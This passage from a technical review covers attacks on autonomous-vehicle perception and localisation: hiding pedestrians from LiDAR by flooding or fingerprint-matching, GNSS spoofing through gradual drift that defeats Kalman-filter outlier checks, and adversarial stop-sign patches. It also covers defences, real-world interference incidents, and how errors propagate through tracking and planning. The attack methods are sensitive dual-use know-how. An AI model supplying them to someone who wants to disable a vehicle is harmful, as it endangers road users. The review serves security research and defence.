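It tested two newer LiDARs, each with a different detector. The Livox Horizon randomises its timing but has no fingerprinting, and the team attacked it by flooding. The Hesai AT128 has fingerprinting, so the team used a new version of the attack that concentrates its pulses on the moments when the sensor scans the object to be hidden. This makes a chance match with the fingerprint much more likely. The attacker needs to know roughly when the sensor scans the object but doesn't have to predict individual shots.

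| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success at 60 km/h | Horizon: detected without attack | AT128: attack success at 60 km/h | AT128: detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

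A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop, so it must detect a pedestrian from at least that far away to avoid hitting them. On the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The braking distance doesn't include reaction time, but a half-second delay would add only about 8 metres, and the attack was strongest farther out.

The remaining 4% of detections would rarely be enough to save the pedestrian. The car takes 0.6 seconds to go from 30 to 20 metres away, and a LiDAR that scans ten times a second makes six scans in that time. If detections were independent, the car would detect the pedestrian at least once in about 22% of approaches. A tracker that requires four detections in a row would almost never confirm the pedestrian.

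Higher speed did not weaken the attack. At 10 to 20 metres, it succeeded in 76% to 83% of cases at speeds up to 40 km/h, and in 85% to 97% at 50 and 60 km/h.

On the AT128, the attack clearly works against fingerprinting beyond 50 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. Between 20 and 30 metres, attack success fell to 50%, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time there even without an attack, so it is unclear how many of the misses the attack caused. The team attributes the drop in attack success mainly to scans in which its device failed to pick up the LiDAR's light, and expects that better equipment could fix this.

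In stationary tests, the new attack removed all the AT128's points in the targeted area and 96% of the XT32's, while ordinary flooding removed at most 20% from either. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of cases for 15 seconds. The XT32's fingerprinting had prevented every crash in the earlier simulation, but that result no longer holds against an attacker who adapts to the sensor. The team did not repeat the simulation with the new attack.

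The researchers also tried an appearing attack at 60 km/h on the older VLP-32c. They placed a false wall, made of about 1,000 points, 20 to 30 metres in front of the car. As with forged signs, a few successful scans may be enough, in this case to trigger hard braking.

### The crash into a mock car

A person drove in the 60 km/h tests, so they don't show how an automated vehicle would respond to the false data. To test this, Sato and colleagues used a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c, controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under flooding, it didn't detect the car and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

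This was the first demonstration of LiDAR spoofing on a vehicle that was driving itself, and it confirms that the error can pass through the whole system. Separate tests at 60 km/h show that the attack can reach a fast car from far away. The team had no room to test a self-driving vehicle at high speed, and it does not report how many runs the crash result is based on.

The vehicle also had little in common with a driverless taxi. Its LiDAR was a first-generation model with neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting, and its software found obstacles by clustering nearby points, without a neural network. The team argues that combining different kinds of sensor is far from a sufficient defence, partly because its attack worked on a real driving system. But that system relied on LiDAR to detect the mock car, so the crash provides little evidence about vehicles whose cameras and radar could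 also have detected it.

According to the 2025 analysis *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a hidden object can lead to a collision only if it is close and hidden nearly continuously, and if LiDAR dominates when the software combines data from its sensors. Whether LiDAR dominates varies by manufacturer and is rarely public.

Nobody outside the companies can easily test the sensors either. The nine-sensor study excluded the LiDARs in Waymo's taxis because Waymo doesn't sell them. Before publishing the road tests, Sato and colleagues informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated vehicles, and they acknowledge that such vehicles may have countermeasures. So the published tests don't establish whether an attacker could hide a pedestrian from a current driverless taxi.

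### Stronger fingerprints and their cost

The most direct way to strengthen a fingerprint is to use more pulses for each measurement, because a longer code is harder to match by chance. Eye safety limits the total light a LiDAR may send out in a given time, however. If N pulses have to share the power of one, each gets 1/N of it. The strength of an echo falls roughly with the square of the distance, so the range shrinks to about

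R/√N

where R is the range with a single pulse. A sensor that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 141 metres with two and 100 metres with four. A safer fingerprint could therefore leave a car with less time to brake for a real obstacle.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, try to avoid this cost by adding information to the two pulses instead of adding more pulses. Their prototype chip varies both the gap between the pulses and their relative strength. For shot k, with gap Δtₖ and strength ratio rₖ, it accepts a pair of pulses with measured gap Δt and ratio r only if

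|Δt − Δtₖ| ≤ τ  and  |r − rₖ| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are small tolerances. The ratio survives the journey because both pulses travel the same path and lose the same proportion of their strength. An attacker who floods the sensor may hit the right gap by chance but is much less likely to match the ratio as well.

Under a flooding attack, the prototype kept 73% of its measurements with the double fingerprint and none without it. To approximate the final design, the team scanned an indoor scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, so the chip has not yet authenticated pulses in real time.

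The team also didn't test the newer attack that defeats fingerprinting. A relay attack like Petit's might still work, because it sends back copies of the sensor's own pulses, which could have the right gap and ratio.

### Recovering the hidden echoes

Another defence from 2026 starts from the fact that flooding drowns out real echoes without removing them. For each direction, a LiDAR records how the strength of the incoming light changes over time. It normally keeps the strongest peak and discards the rest of this waveform. Under attack, the strongest peak usually comes from the attacker, but the real echo is still in the discarded data. In Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, the waveform is modelled as

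A = L + F + noise

where L contains the real echoes and F the attacker's pulses. Newer LiDARs help to separate the two because they measure in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same pulses reach all of its receivers at the same moment. Real echoes arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances. A neural network learns to recognise this difference and masks the attacker's pulses, after which the sensor picks the strongest remaining peak.

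Simply subtracting the average of the simultaneous waveforms performed poorly. One set of simulated attacks reduced the detector's average precision from about 70 out of 100 to zero. Subtraction raised it to at most 4, while the neural network raised it to about 65.

Yoshida and colleagues also tested the network on a production-ready LiDAR that measures in 96 directions at once. The flooding attack reduced vehicle detection almost to zero, so at least one recent sensor is still vulnerable. After reconstruction, the best detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. The researchers had trained the network only on simulated attacks, without recordings from this sensor.

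The network processes about 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for driving, but it needed a high-end graphics card. The LiDAR also has to output waveform data that current products normally discard. The physical tests used a known flooding attack, and an attacker who knew how the network separates pulses might find a way to make it fail.

### When the sensor knows less than it should

A vehicle can notice that something is wrong even if it can't recover the scene. In Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability*, a researcher explains that an attacker can erase part of the view while the false signals go "fully unnoticed by the system". In this removal attack, the affected area looks empty. Flooding, by contrast, leaves a cloud of random points, which is rare in normal driving and should be easy to detect. Timing randomisation and fingerprinting therefore help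 even when they don't stop the attack, because they force the attacker to use a more conspicuous method.

Sato and colleagues recommend that vehicles check for this pattern and respond, for example by slowing down. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 metres to stop at 60 km/h needs only about 5 at 30 km/h. Under attack at 30 km/h, the Horizon's detector still found the pedestrian in 22% of cases between 10 and 20 metres. These occasional detections might be enough if the car has already flagged its LiDAR as unreliable and is programmed to stop at any sign of an obstacle.

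Unlike a sticker on a sign, flooding could therefore trigger a minimal risk condition, but an attacker could use this to stop vehicles on purpose. A stationary car is usually safer than one that can't detect pedestrians, but not if it has stopped in the middle of a motorway.

Other types of LiDAR may be harder to attack. Frequency-modulated sensors send a continuous beam and compare its changing frequency with that of the returning light, which gives them some protection against pulses from other sources. Nonaka and colleagues say the cost of these sensors still limits their use in cars. Sensors that operate at a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres can use more power without harming the eye, which would leave more room for complex fingerprints. The nine-sensor study tested neither type.

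Fingerprinting doesn't help if the attacker only redirects the sensor's own light. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines attacks that do this with mirrors, but its road tests covered one family of rotating LiDARs at low speed and in dry weather. According to *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, 2026), earlier research on laser spoofing also largely ignored how weather affects both attacks and defences. A manufacturer whose operational design domain (ODD) includes rain therefore can't assume that results from dry roads also hold in rain.

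### Attacks on the vehicle's position

Many vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are. Their software compares each scan with earlier scans or a map to calculate how far the vehicle has moved. False points can distort this comparison and make the vehicle misjudge its position, even if it detects every obstacle correctly.

Buildings, kerbs and poles used to give city streets some protection, because they provide many real features for the software to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose false points change from scan to scan in a way that misleads the matching. The paper reports much higher success in cities and indoor spaces, where earlier attacks often failed.

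Their defence compares the LiDAR's position estimate with the movement measured by inertial sensors, which a laser can't influence. The team reports that this detects the attack and reduces the resulting position error. Because inertial estimates drift over time, an error that builds up very slowly would presumably be harder to detect than a sudden jump.

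## False satellite navigation signals

Satellite navigation (GNSS) gives a vehicle its position on Earth, whereas cameras and LiDAR locate it relative to nearby objects. GNSS relies on faint radio signals in a published format, so an attacker can imitate them and make the vehicle miscalculate its position.

### Position from travel times

Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time of sending. The receiver measures when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. A GPS satellite orbits about 20,000 km up, so the signal takes roughly 0.07 seconds to reach the ground. A timing error of ten nanoseconds changes the calculated distance by 3 metres.

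Satellites carry atomic clocks, but a car's receiver has a cheap one, and its error b distorts every measurement equally. For satellite i at the known position sᵢ, the receiver at position p measures

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − p| + c·b

The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. With more than four, it can detect one faulty satellite by checking whether all the distances fit a single position. The check doesn't detect a forger who imitates every satellite consistently, because the false distances all fit the same false position.

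Each GPS satellite transmits a different code of 1,023 steps. To measure a signal's arrival time, the receiver shifts its own copy of the code until it lines up with the incoming signal. Receivers need this method because the signal is so weak. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about −21 decibels relative to the noise, which is less than a hundredth of the noise's power.

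The codes in civil satellite navigation signals are public because receivers from any manufacturer must know them, so a forger can use them too. Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPS-IDS* that civil GPS lacks the encryption and authentication of the military version.

### Jamming, spoofing and the gradual takeover

Jamming typically makes a receiver lose its position and report the loss, so the vehicle can switch to its other sensors. A spoofed receiver instead gives a false position without reporting a fault.

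A crude spoofing attack is detectable because the receiver briefly loses the real satellites and then its reported position jumps. A gradual takeover produces neither sign. The false signals are at first aligned with the real ones, so the receiver still finds a match where it expects one. As the false signals become stronger, the receiver starts to track them instead. The attacker then gradually shifts their timing, which moves the calculated position.

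Jiménez and colleagues cite a catalogue of attack methods that rates this kind of takeover as very unlikely because of the knowledge and equipment it requires. They argue that cheap programmable radios have made it much more feasible. In their test, false signals described a car moving at steady speeds of up to 200 km/h. Commercial units that vehicles and roadside stations use to exchange position messages accepted the false positions without detecting the attack. The test shows that one car could mislead others about its position, but it did not involve a car that steers by satellite position.

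### How a vehicle blends its position estimates

A driverless car must locate itself to within centimetres, and no single sensor provides that accuracy everywhere. Satellite signals bounce off buildings, LiDAR matching works less well in rain or when the map is out of date, and inertial estimates drift. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes how Baidu's Apollo software combines the three. Apollo receives inertial measurements 200 times a second, LiDAR positions five times a second and satellite positions once a second.

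Apollo blends them with a Kalman filter, the most common method for this task. The filter stores an estimate x of the position and a variance P that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. Inertial measurements move the estimate forward, and P grows. When a satellite or LiDAR position z with variance R arrives, the filter corrects the estimate. For movement in one direction, such as sideways across the lane, the correction is

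K = P / (P + R)  and  new x = x + K(z − x)

K is the weight of the new measurement. It is high if the filter is unsure of its own estimate and low if the measurement is uncertain. Before the correction, the filter tests for outliers and typically rejects or tones down a measurement if

(z − x)² / (P + R) > 3.84

An honest measurement exceeds this limit about 5% of the time, while a sudden jump of several metres almost always does.

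Suppose the filter's uncertainty (the square root of P) is 5 cm and a satellite position's uncertainty is 10 cm. The filter then rejects any satellite position more than 22 cm from its estimate. A false position 20 cm to the right passes, but K is 0.2, so the estimate moves only 4 cm. The next LiDAR positions move it back.

Suppose LiDAR matching has been poor for a while and the filter's uncertainty has grown to 30 cm. The limit rises to 62 cm and K to 0.9, so a false position 60 cm to the right moves the estimate by 54 cm. The filter's uncertainty also falls, because it treats the false position as a good measurement. If a correct LiDAR position with an uncertainty of 15 cm arrives next, it is 54 cm from the estimate. The limit is now 35 cm, so the filter rejects the correct position as an outlier.

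### Three metres in thirty seconds

An attacker can also avoid large jumps by shifting the false position gradually. If it drifts sideways at 0.1 metres per second and the receiver calculates ten positions a second, the error grows by 1 cm from one position to the next, which is well within normal noise. After 30 seconds the error is 3 metres, most of the width of a lane.

Inertial sensors hardly help against such a slow drift. A drift that takes ten seconds to reach full speed implies a sideways acceleration of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity. A road that tilts by 0.06 degrees has the same effect on the sensor. Once the drift speed is constant, it implies no acceleration.

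Comparing the reported position with a map doesn't reveal the false signal either. As the false position drifts to the right, the controller steers left to compensate, so the reported position stays in the middle of the lane on the map while the car crosses the line on the left.

Map matching exposes the drift only if the vehicle compares the map with something it measures independently, such as lane lines, kerbs or buildings. If that comparison is accurate to 30 cm, the vehicle can detect the error after about three seconds. On a snow-covered road without distinctive surroundings, it may have nothing to compare with the map. An error along the road is harder to detect than one across it, because lane lines look much the same 20 metres further on. The vehicle may not detect such an error until the next bend or junction.

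### "Drift with Devil"

In 2020, many researchers expected this kind of blending to defeat GPS spoofing, because the satellite position is only one of several inputs. Shen and colleagues tested this on Apollo's filter, which had an average error of 5.4 cm in its developers' road tests.

The researchers first searched for the largest position error that spoofing could cause within ten seconds, using a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California. In 76% of the ten-second windows, no sequence of false positions shifted the estimated position by the 0.9 metres that would take a car off a local road. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the error stayed below 8 cm.

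In 14% of the windows, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. The filter had begun to reject the LiDAR positions as outliers and relied only on the false satellite positions. The team calls this the take-over effect. It was most strongly associated with times when the uncertainty estimates from the filter and the LiDAR matching were both high.

An attacker can't create those moments or observe them directly. The FusionRipper attack therefore assumes that the attacker follows the car and keeps its satellite position slightly wrong. When the car begins to drift within its lane, the filter is probably in an uncertain phase, so the attacker increases the error.

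The team tested FusionRipper on the Sunnyvale recording and on five drives from KAIST Complex Urban, a public dataset. The public drives lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR matching needs, so the researchers substituted perfect LiDAR positions, which should have made the attack harder. They counted an attack as successful if it caused a large enough error within two minutes.

| Test | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
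|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each drive, lowest result of the six | 97% | 91.3% |
| Settings chosen on other drives, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Sunnyvale drive, with the car's steering response calculated | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Sunnyvale drive, random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Later papers tend to quote the first row, but it applies only if the attacker already knows which settings work best on that drive. The second is more realistic, although the attacker would still need trial runs on cars of the same model. The researchers used at most five minutes of each drive, so the six drives together cover less than half an hour. Each percentage is the share of starting moments from which the attack succeeded, and many of those moments are only seconds apart.

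In a driving simulator, the complete Apollo software steered the car into a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Its obstacle detection was running, but Apollo relied on the position estimate alone to keep the car on the road. In all of these tests, the team inserted the false positions into the data and transmitted no radio signals. The team did not attack a real vehicle because of the cost and the legal restrictions on spoofing. They could not determine whether companies such as Waymo use a filter with the same weakness, because Apollo's was the only production-grade one publicly available.

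### Tests on vehicles since then

*Drift with Devil* mentions earlier work that spoofed the GPS of Tesla cars, so the radio attack works on production cars. It is harder to find a test of what happens when a driverless system combines the false position with data from other sensors.

In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) applied the position errors from a recorded FusionRipper attack to a full-size development vehicle. The vehicle was driving itself with the open-source software Autoware, in a lane marked out in a car park. At 14 km/h, it drifted 2.6 metres from the middle of the lane before the team pressed the emergency stop to keep it from hitting the kerb. At 7 km/h, it drifted 2.2 metres.

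The team tested a defence called LD³, which compares the blended position with the lane lines and stops the vehicle if they disagree for long enough. With LD³ on, the vehicle strayed no more than about 0.4 metres on average and stopped within 10 cm of the middle of the lane. The team ran this test three times at each speed.

In this test, the researchers again inserted the position errors in software, and they calculated the lane lines from the vehicle's true position because Autoware's lane detector gave its results only in pixels. The test therefore shows that a false position can make a real vehicle leave its lane, and that correct lane data can prevent this. The team separately used recorded drives to study how well a camera would supply that data during an attack.

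On four recorded drives, LD³ detected every attack without a false alarm. In normal driving, the lane lines and the blended position always agreed to within 0.6 metres. A drift of 0.1 metres per second would exceed that limit after six seconds. Lane lines are missing at most junctions, but the attacker can't choose where the filter becomes uncertain. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal on a stretch without markings.

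Detecting the attack was not enough to stop it. When the car braked hard but kept steering by the false position, the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time on one motorway drive, because the car needed about seven seconds to stop at that speed and the error grew in that time. LD³ therefore steers mainly by the lane lines while it brakes. An attacker who distorted both the satellite position and the lane markings might defeat it, but the researchers did not test that combination. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar comparison of camera, map and satellite position, tested in a simulator and on public data.

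Other defences compare the satellite position with the vehicle's own motion. Abrar and colleagues recorded real GPS spoofing on an autonomous test vehicle, so their data include false radio signals. Their detector uses a simplified model of how a vehicle moves and reached an F1 score of up to 94.4%. This score combines the share of attacks it detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

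*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) focuses on slow drifts in the reported position. Because each position may look plausible by itself, the detector tracks how the disagreement between satellite and vehicle motion develops over time. It scored highest of the models compared on two of three subsets of the same real-world data, with 95.4% and 97.8%.

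These scores are hard to translate into road use. A detector that makes ten checks a second and is wrongly triggered by one in every thousand would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Shen and colleagues also found that a motion-based method that works well on drones was barely better than guessing on road vehicles. On one winding route, its motion model was off by about a metre within a second, and an error of half a metre can take a car out of a narrow lane.

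### Authentication and directional antennas

A more direct defence is to make the signals harder to forge. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, now attaches a short code to its navigation messages. It calculates the code with a secret key, then releases the key a little later so that receivers can check the code. A forger can't produce valid codes before the key is released. This service, called OSNMA, became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Inside GNSS (2026) describes a shift in early 2026 from technical rollout to adoption by receiver makers and operators.

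OSNMA proves that the message is genuine, but the receiver calculates its position from the signal's arrival time. An attacker can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it with a delay. The authentication code remains valid, but a delay of 100 nanoseconds adds 30 metres to the measured distance. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that the service authenticates data, not ranging.

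OSNMA's terms of use are an even greater obstacle for a vehicle maker. They limit it to purposes that don't affect human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. The EU does not certify civilian receivers for OSNMA and has no current plans to. A manufacturer could still use OSNMA to catch simple forgeries, but couldn't base a safety case on it alone.

The EU also plans a Signal Authentication Service, which will authenticate the ranging signal itself on one Galileo frequency. Its operators are still qualifying its critical parts. The EU's next generation of satellites will authenticate both data and ranging in the open service. EUSPA, the EU space agency that provides OSNMA, also plans to use it to authenticate GPS navigation data, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

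Researchers have designed vehicle software around Chimera, a scheme that authenticates GPS signals at intervals. The vehicle needs other sensors to cover the time between authentications. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) uses LiDAR for this, and earlier work used inertial sensors and wheel rotation.

A receiver with two or more antennas a short distance apart can check for spoofing without any change to the satellites. Genuine signals come from all over the sky, while those from a single spoofer all come from one direction. The receiver can estimate a signal's direction from the small differences in when it reaches each antenna. It can also reduce its sensitivity towards a jammer, but it then loses any satellites in that part of the sky. *Drift with Devil* warns that advanced spoofers can get around such checks, presumably by transmitting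 from several directions. In a city, buildings also reflect genuine signals, so an unexpected direction doesn't prove an attack.

Authenticating signals or checking the direction they come from does not restore the vehicle's position once an attacker has drowned out the real signals. Inertial sensors can fill a short gap, but during a longer one the vehicle must use LiDAR or cameras to find its position, or conclude that it has left its operational design domain (ODD).

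### Interference recorded in service

Satellite interference is easier to track than doctored stop signs, because aircraft and ships broadcast their positions and anyone who collects the broadcasts can spot where they fail. Nobody knows how many doctored stop signs are on public roads.

On the evening of 9 November 2026, satellite navigation failed or degraded for about 20 minutes over the Netherlands and neighbouring areas. Seven flights bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport reported problems but landed safely, according to ioplus' *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). One tracking website counted around fifty affected aircraft. An analyst using similar data counted about eighty, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026).

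Dutch air traffic control considers jamming the likely cause, and the Dutch regulator for digital infrastructure is investigating. The analyst's reconstruction points to a transmitter at sea, about 150 to 200 km north of the island of Texel. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the wider area, but nobody has established that any of them was responsible.

Hunt (2026) reports in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, navigation systems on ships in the Persian Gulf placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Spoofing clearly played a part, because jamming alone would have left the ships without a position. Hunt attributes such interference to militaries and affiliated groups, which use it against drones and missiles, and notes that commercial ships were not the target.

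The totals include both jamming and spoofing, and they differ widely. Windward, a shipping intelligence firm, counted more than 1,100 affected ships on the first day. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 ships and 1,735 events up to 3 March, most of them lasting three to four hours. Its daily count rose from 350 events to 672 within days. Both are private firms with their own methods, so their figures are more reliable for the trend than for the exact number of ships.

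Government figures are scarcer. *GPS Jamming Explained* (Shukla, 2026) reports that India's government confirmed 1,951 cases of GPS interference between November 2023 and November 2025, or nearly three a day. *Bruiaj masiv al GPS-ului de-a lungul întregului Flanc Estic al NATO* (Antena 3, 2026) reports that Denmark recorded the highest number and longest duration of disruptions so far in August 2026, and that one cargo ship in the Baltic lost its signal for about 24 hours. For spoofing alone, *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (Gaur, 2026) cites a United Nations research institute's estimate that cases in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024.

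Evidence about road vehicles is mostly anecdotal. Unlike aircraft, cars don't broadcast their positions publicly, so outsiders can't count disruptions in the same way. In 2024, Moscow residents complained that map, taxi and food delivery apps were malfunctioning, according to Pravda Ukrainy's *Thousands of passenger flight signals jammed over war zones*. Experts suspected that Russian defences against Ukrainian drones were the cause, and the Russian authorities did not comment.

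A fleet operator can log every time its receivers lose their signals or contradict the other sensors, and calculate a rate per thousand hours of driving. Most of this interference affects vehicles that nobody targeted, so for the vehicle it is more like a road hazard such as fog than an attack. The operator can calculate the rate for a given city and use it in a risk estimate.

Aviation figures are a poor substitute for such a log. An aircraft at 3,000 metres has a clear line to a ship's transmitter roughly 200 km away, but the curve of the Earth blocks the signal to a car beyond about 20 km, and buildings often block it sooner. The transmitter suspected in the Dutch case probably would not have reached a taxi in Amsterdam. A local jammer could disrupt every car in a street without appearing on any map of air traffic.

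A good log can still go out of date overnight, as the Gulf figures show, because the rate of interference depends on wars rather than the season. The log also covers only interference that the vehicle notices, such as jamming, which leaves a gap in the record. A position drift of a centimetre at a time may go unrecorded.

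## From a deceived sensor to an unsafe manoeuvre, and the checks in between

A detector's error has to pass through tracking, sensor fusion, planning and control before it changes how the vehicle moves. Each stage can absorb the error or make it worse, and a stage that protects against one kind of attack may make another more effective. For example, a tracker that waits for several detections before confirming an object discards a brief phantom, but it also takes longer to confirm a pedestrian whom an attack hides in most frames.

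### Three detections in twenty frames

Suppose a hiding attack makes a detector miss an obstacle in 90% of frames. The tracker confirms an obstacle once it has three detections within 20 frames, or one second at twenty frames a second. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a detection, the chance of at least three is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two:

P(X ≥ 3) = 1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ − 190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸ = 1 − 0.122 − 0.270 − 0.285 ≈ 0.32

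The tracker therefore still confirms the obstacle about 32% of the time. If the car has two seconds before it must brake, the chance rises to at least 54%.

If the three detections have to be consecutive, the chance of confirmation within 20 frames drops to only about 1.6%. But the stricter rule also rejects more phantoms. A projected pedestrian that the detector reports in 10% of frames has the same 32% chance of confirmation under the lenient rule and 1.6% under the strict one. A developer who adjusts only this rule therefore has to accept either more missed real objects or more confirmed phantoms.

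If the tracker confirmed the obstacle before the attack began, the attack has to make the tracker drop it. Apollo's tracker drops an obstacle after six consecutive misses. Any given six frames have a 53% chance of all being misses, so the tracker soon drops the obstacle. With a setting of forty, the chance for any given forty frames is 1.5%.

Real frames are not independent, which also applies to the memorisation formula for signs. The table shows what happens if neighbouring frames share the same outcome but the detector still finds the obstacle in 10% of frames on average.

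| Frames in a row with the same outcome | Independent outcomes in 20 frames | Chance of confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32% |
| 2 | 10 | 26% |
| 4 | 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 2 | 19% |
| 20 | 1 | 10% |

Correlation between frames can raise or lower the chance that the tracker confirms the obstacle. If frames succeed or fail in groups of four, one successful group provides more than the three detections the tracker needs, so confirmation becomes more likely. If all 20 frames share one outcome, the tracker confirms the obstacle in only one approach out of ten. A manufacturer therefore can't calculate the risk from an average miss rate and needs recordings of whole approaches.

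### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

In the stop-sign simulations described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that five published pairings of attack and detector caused no violations in ten approaches at each speed. The pairing with the highest model-level success, RP2 against YOLO v2, scored 71.2%, but that figure averages nine distance bands, and in the five farthest YOLO v2 couldn't find an unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, the range that matters most for a car at 25 mph, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

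SIB's pattern failed for a similar reason. YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker had confirmed the sign before a car at 30 mph had to brake.

The team traced these failures partly to the pictures used to design the patterns. Earlier attacks chose the size of the sign evenly from a range. A camera approaching at constant speed records small images of the sign far more often than large ones. Because s = fL/D, the car travels a distance of (fL/s²)·ds while the image grows from s to s + ds pixels, so the share of frames at size s follows

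p(s) ∝ 1/s²

The camera records the sign at around 30 pixels four times as often as at around 60, so the team weighted the sizes accordingly. It also left out distances shorter than the braking distance and those too great for the detector to find a normal sign. Each change alone raised the violation rate by 20 to 28 percentage points on average, and the two together raised it by about 70.

| Speed | RP2 on YOLO v2 | FTE on YOLO v3 | FTE on YOLO v5 |
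|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 30 mph | – | 100% | 80% |
| 35 mph | – | – | 100% |

The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line with the redesigned patterns. The original patterns scored 0% in all six cases. Dashes mark combinations the team left out because the car sometimes crossed the line even without an attack. Higher speed favours the attacker because the car must detect the sign from farther away, where it looks smaller.

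Braking strength also mattered. In further tests at 35 mph, the team combined three tracker settings with gentle and hard braking. The redesigned pattern caused violations in about 98% of runs on average and the original in 18%. All of the original pattern's violations occurred with gentle braking, since a car that brakes harder can detect the sign later and still stop in time.

The gap between model-level and system-level success was smaller for pedestrians. A published T-shirt pattern caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs in its original form, and in 82% after a redesign. It would therefore be too broad to conclude from the stop-sign tests that attacks on detectors don't affect driving.

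The simulation also treated frames as independent. If the measured attack success at some distance was 60%, the software deleted each detection there with 60% probability. Real misses probably come in longer runs, which would make the tracker drop a sign more often. The original attacks may therefore be somewhat more dangerous than the 0% result would imply.

### Steering commands that never reach the wheels

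Wang and colleagues assembled their own driving system. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) instead attacked three complete driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. Other teams had entered these agents in the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in the CARLA simulator. The attacker knew the parameters of each agent's neural network but not the rest of its software, and could place one printed patch at a chosen spot.

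A patch on a straight road made all three agents stop. The result was the same in three trials with TCP. Neither a patch of random noise nor one designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting had any effect.

Patches meant to steer the car changed the direction planned by the TCP and NEAT networks, both on the straight road and in a right turn, but the cars stayed on course. Both agents compare the planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. A controller then calculates the steering command from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, which can smooth out a false command.

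TCP left its lane only after the researchers switched off its rules, and NEAT completed the turn even then. The researchers estimate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

No similar rule overrode the false stop. The GPS point shows where the car should go, but not whether it has a reason to brake, and developers are understandably reluctant to let software cancel braking. An attacker who wants a car to stop in front of a lorry therefore faces fewer checks than one who wants it to swerve.

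The GPS rule depends on a correct position, and Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not alter GPS data. A false satellite signal might disable the protection or make it cause the swerve. The simulator's lighting effects had also bleached the patch's colours until the team disabled them, so a printed patch might work less well in real sunlight.

### A planner that enlarges small errors

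Planning can also make an error worse. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained three planners on recorded drives through German junctions. Each planner takes 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its position in the lane and the ten nearest road users, and predicts a path 20 steps long.

Without an attack, the end of the path was off by less than 8 centimetres. The researchers then searched for the most harmful change to the 97 numbers, altering each by no more than 0.05 in its own unit, or 5 centimetres for a position in metres. The changes found by a one-step search moved the end of the path by about 2 to 3 metres, and those found by a repeated search moved it by up to about 8 metres.

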